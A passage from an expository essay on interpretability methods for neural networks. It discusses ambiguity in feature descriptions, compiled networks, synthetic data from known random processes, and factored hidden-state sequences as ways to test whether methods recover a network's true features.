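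Even when the position is known, researchers still have to choose which features to describe it with. They can describe a square as holding a white piece, or as holding a piece that belongs to the player whose turn it is. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. Both are exact, and only experiments on the network can show which one it uses.

Compiled networks remove this uncertainty. The experimenter writes a program and translates it into weights, and so knows what the variables are and where the network stores them. If an interpretability method cannot find them, the method is at fault. Success is less informative because the weights were not trained. For example, a compiler might give every variable its own dimensions, so the method would not be tested on superposition.

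With data from a known random process, the experimenter knows how the data were generated but lets training determine the weights. For the artificial months, the program picks a point on a circle and then selects which of the 12 features are active. One could reasonably call either the position on the circle or the 12 months the true features. The narrow networks kept mainly the circle, while the widest gave each month its own direction. The best description therefore depended on the network's width, even though the process was the same.

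Sequences make it possible to test whether a network separates the parts of a process. Suppose a process has two hidden parts, each with three possible states, and the parts remain independent given the symbols seen so far. To predict the next symbol, a network can track how likely each state is. If it treats the nine combinations as separate states, it needs eight numbers, because the ninth probability follows from the others. If it tracks the two parts separately, it needs only four, two for each part. An experimenter could count the dimensions that the activations occupy, then change one part's numbers and check whether predictions about the other stay the same. The eggs and cubes pose the same problem, but here the process is known and the network's behaviour can help decide between the two descriptions.
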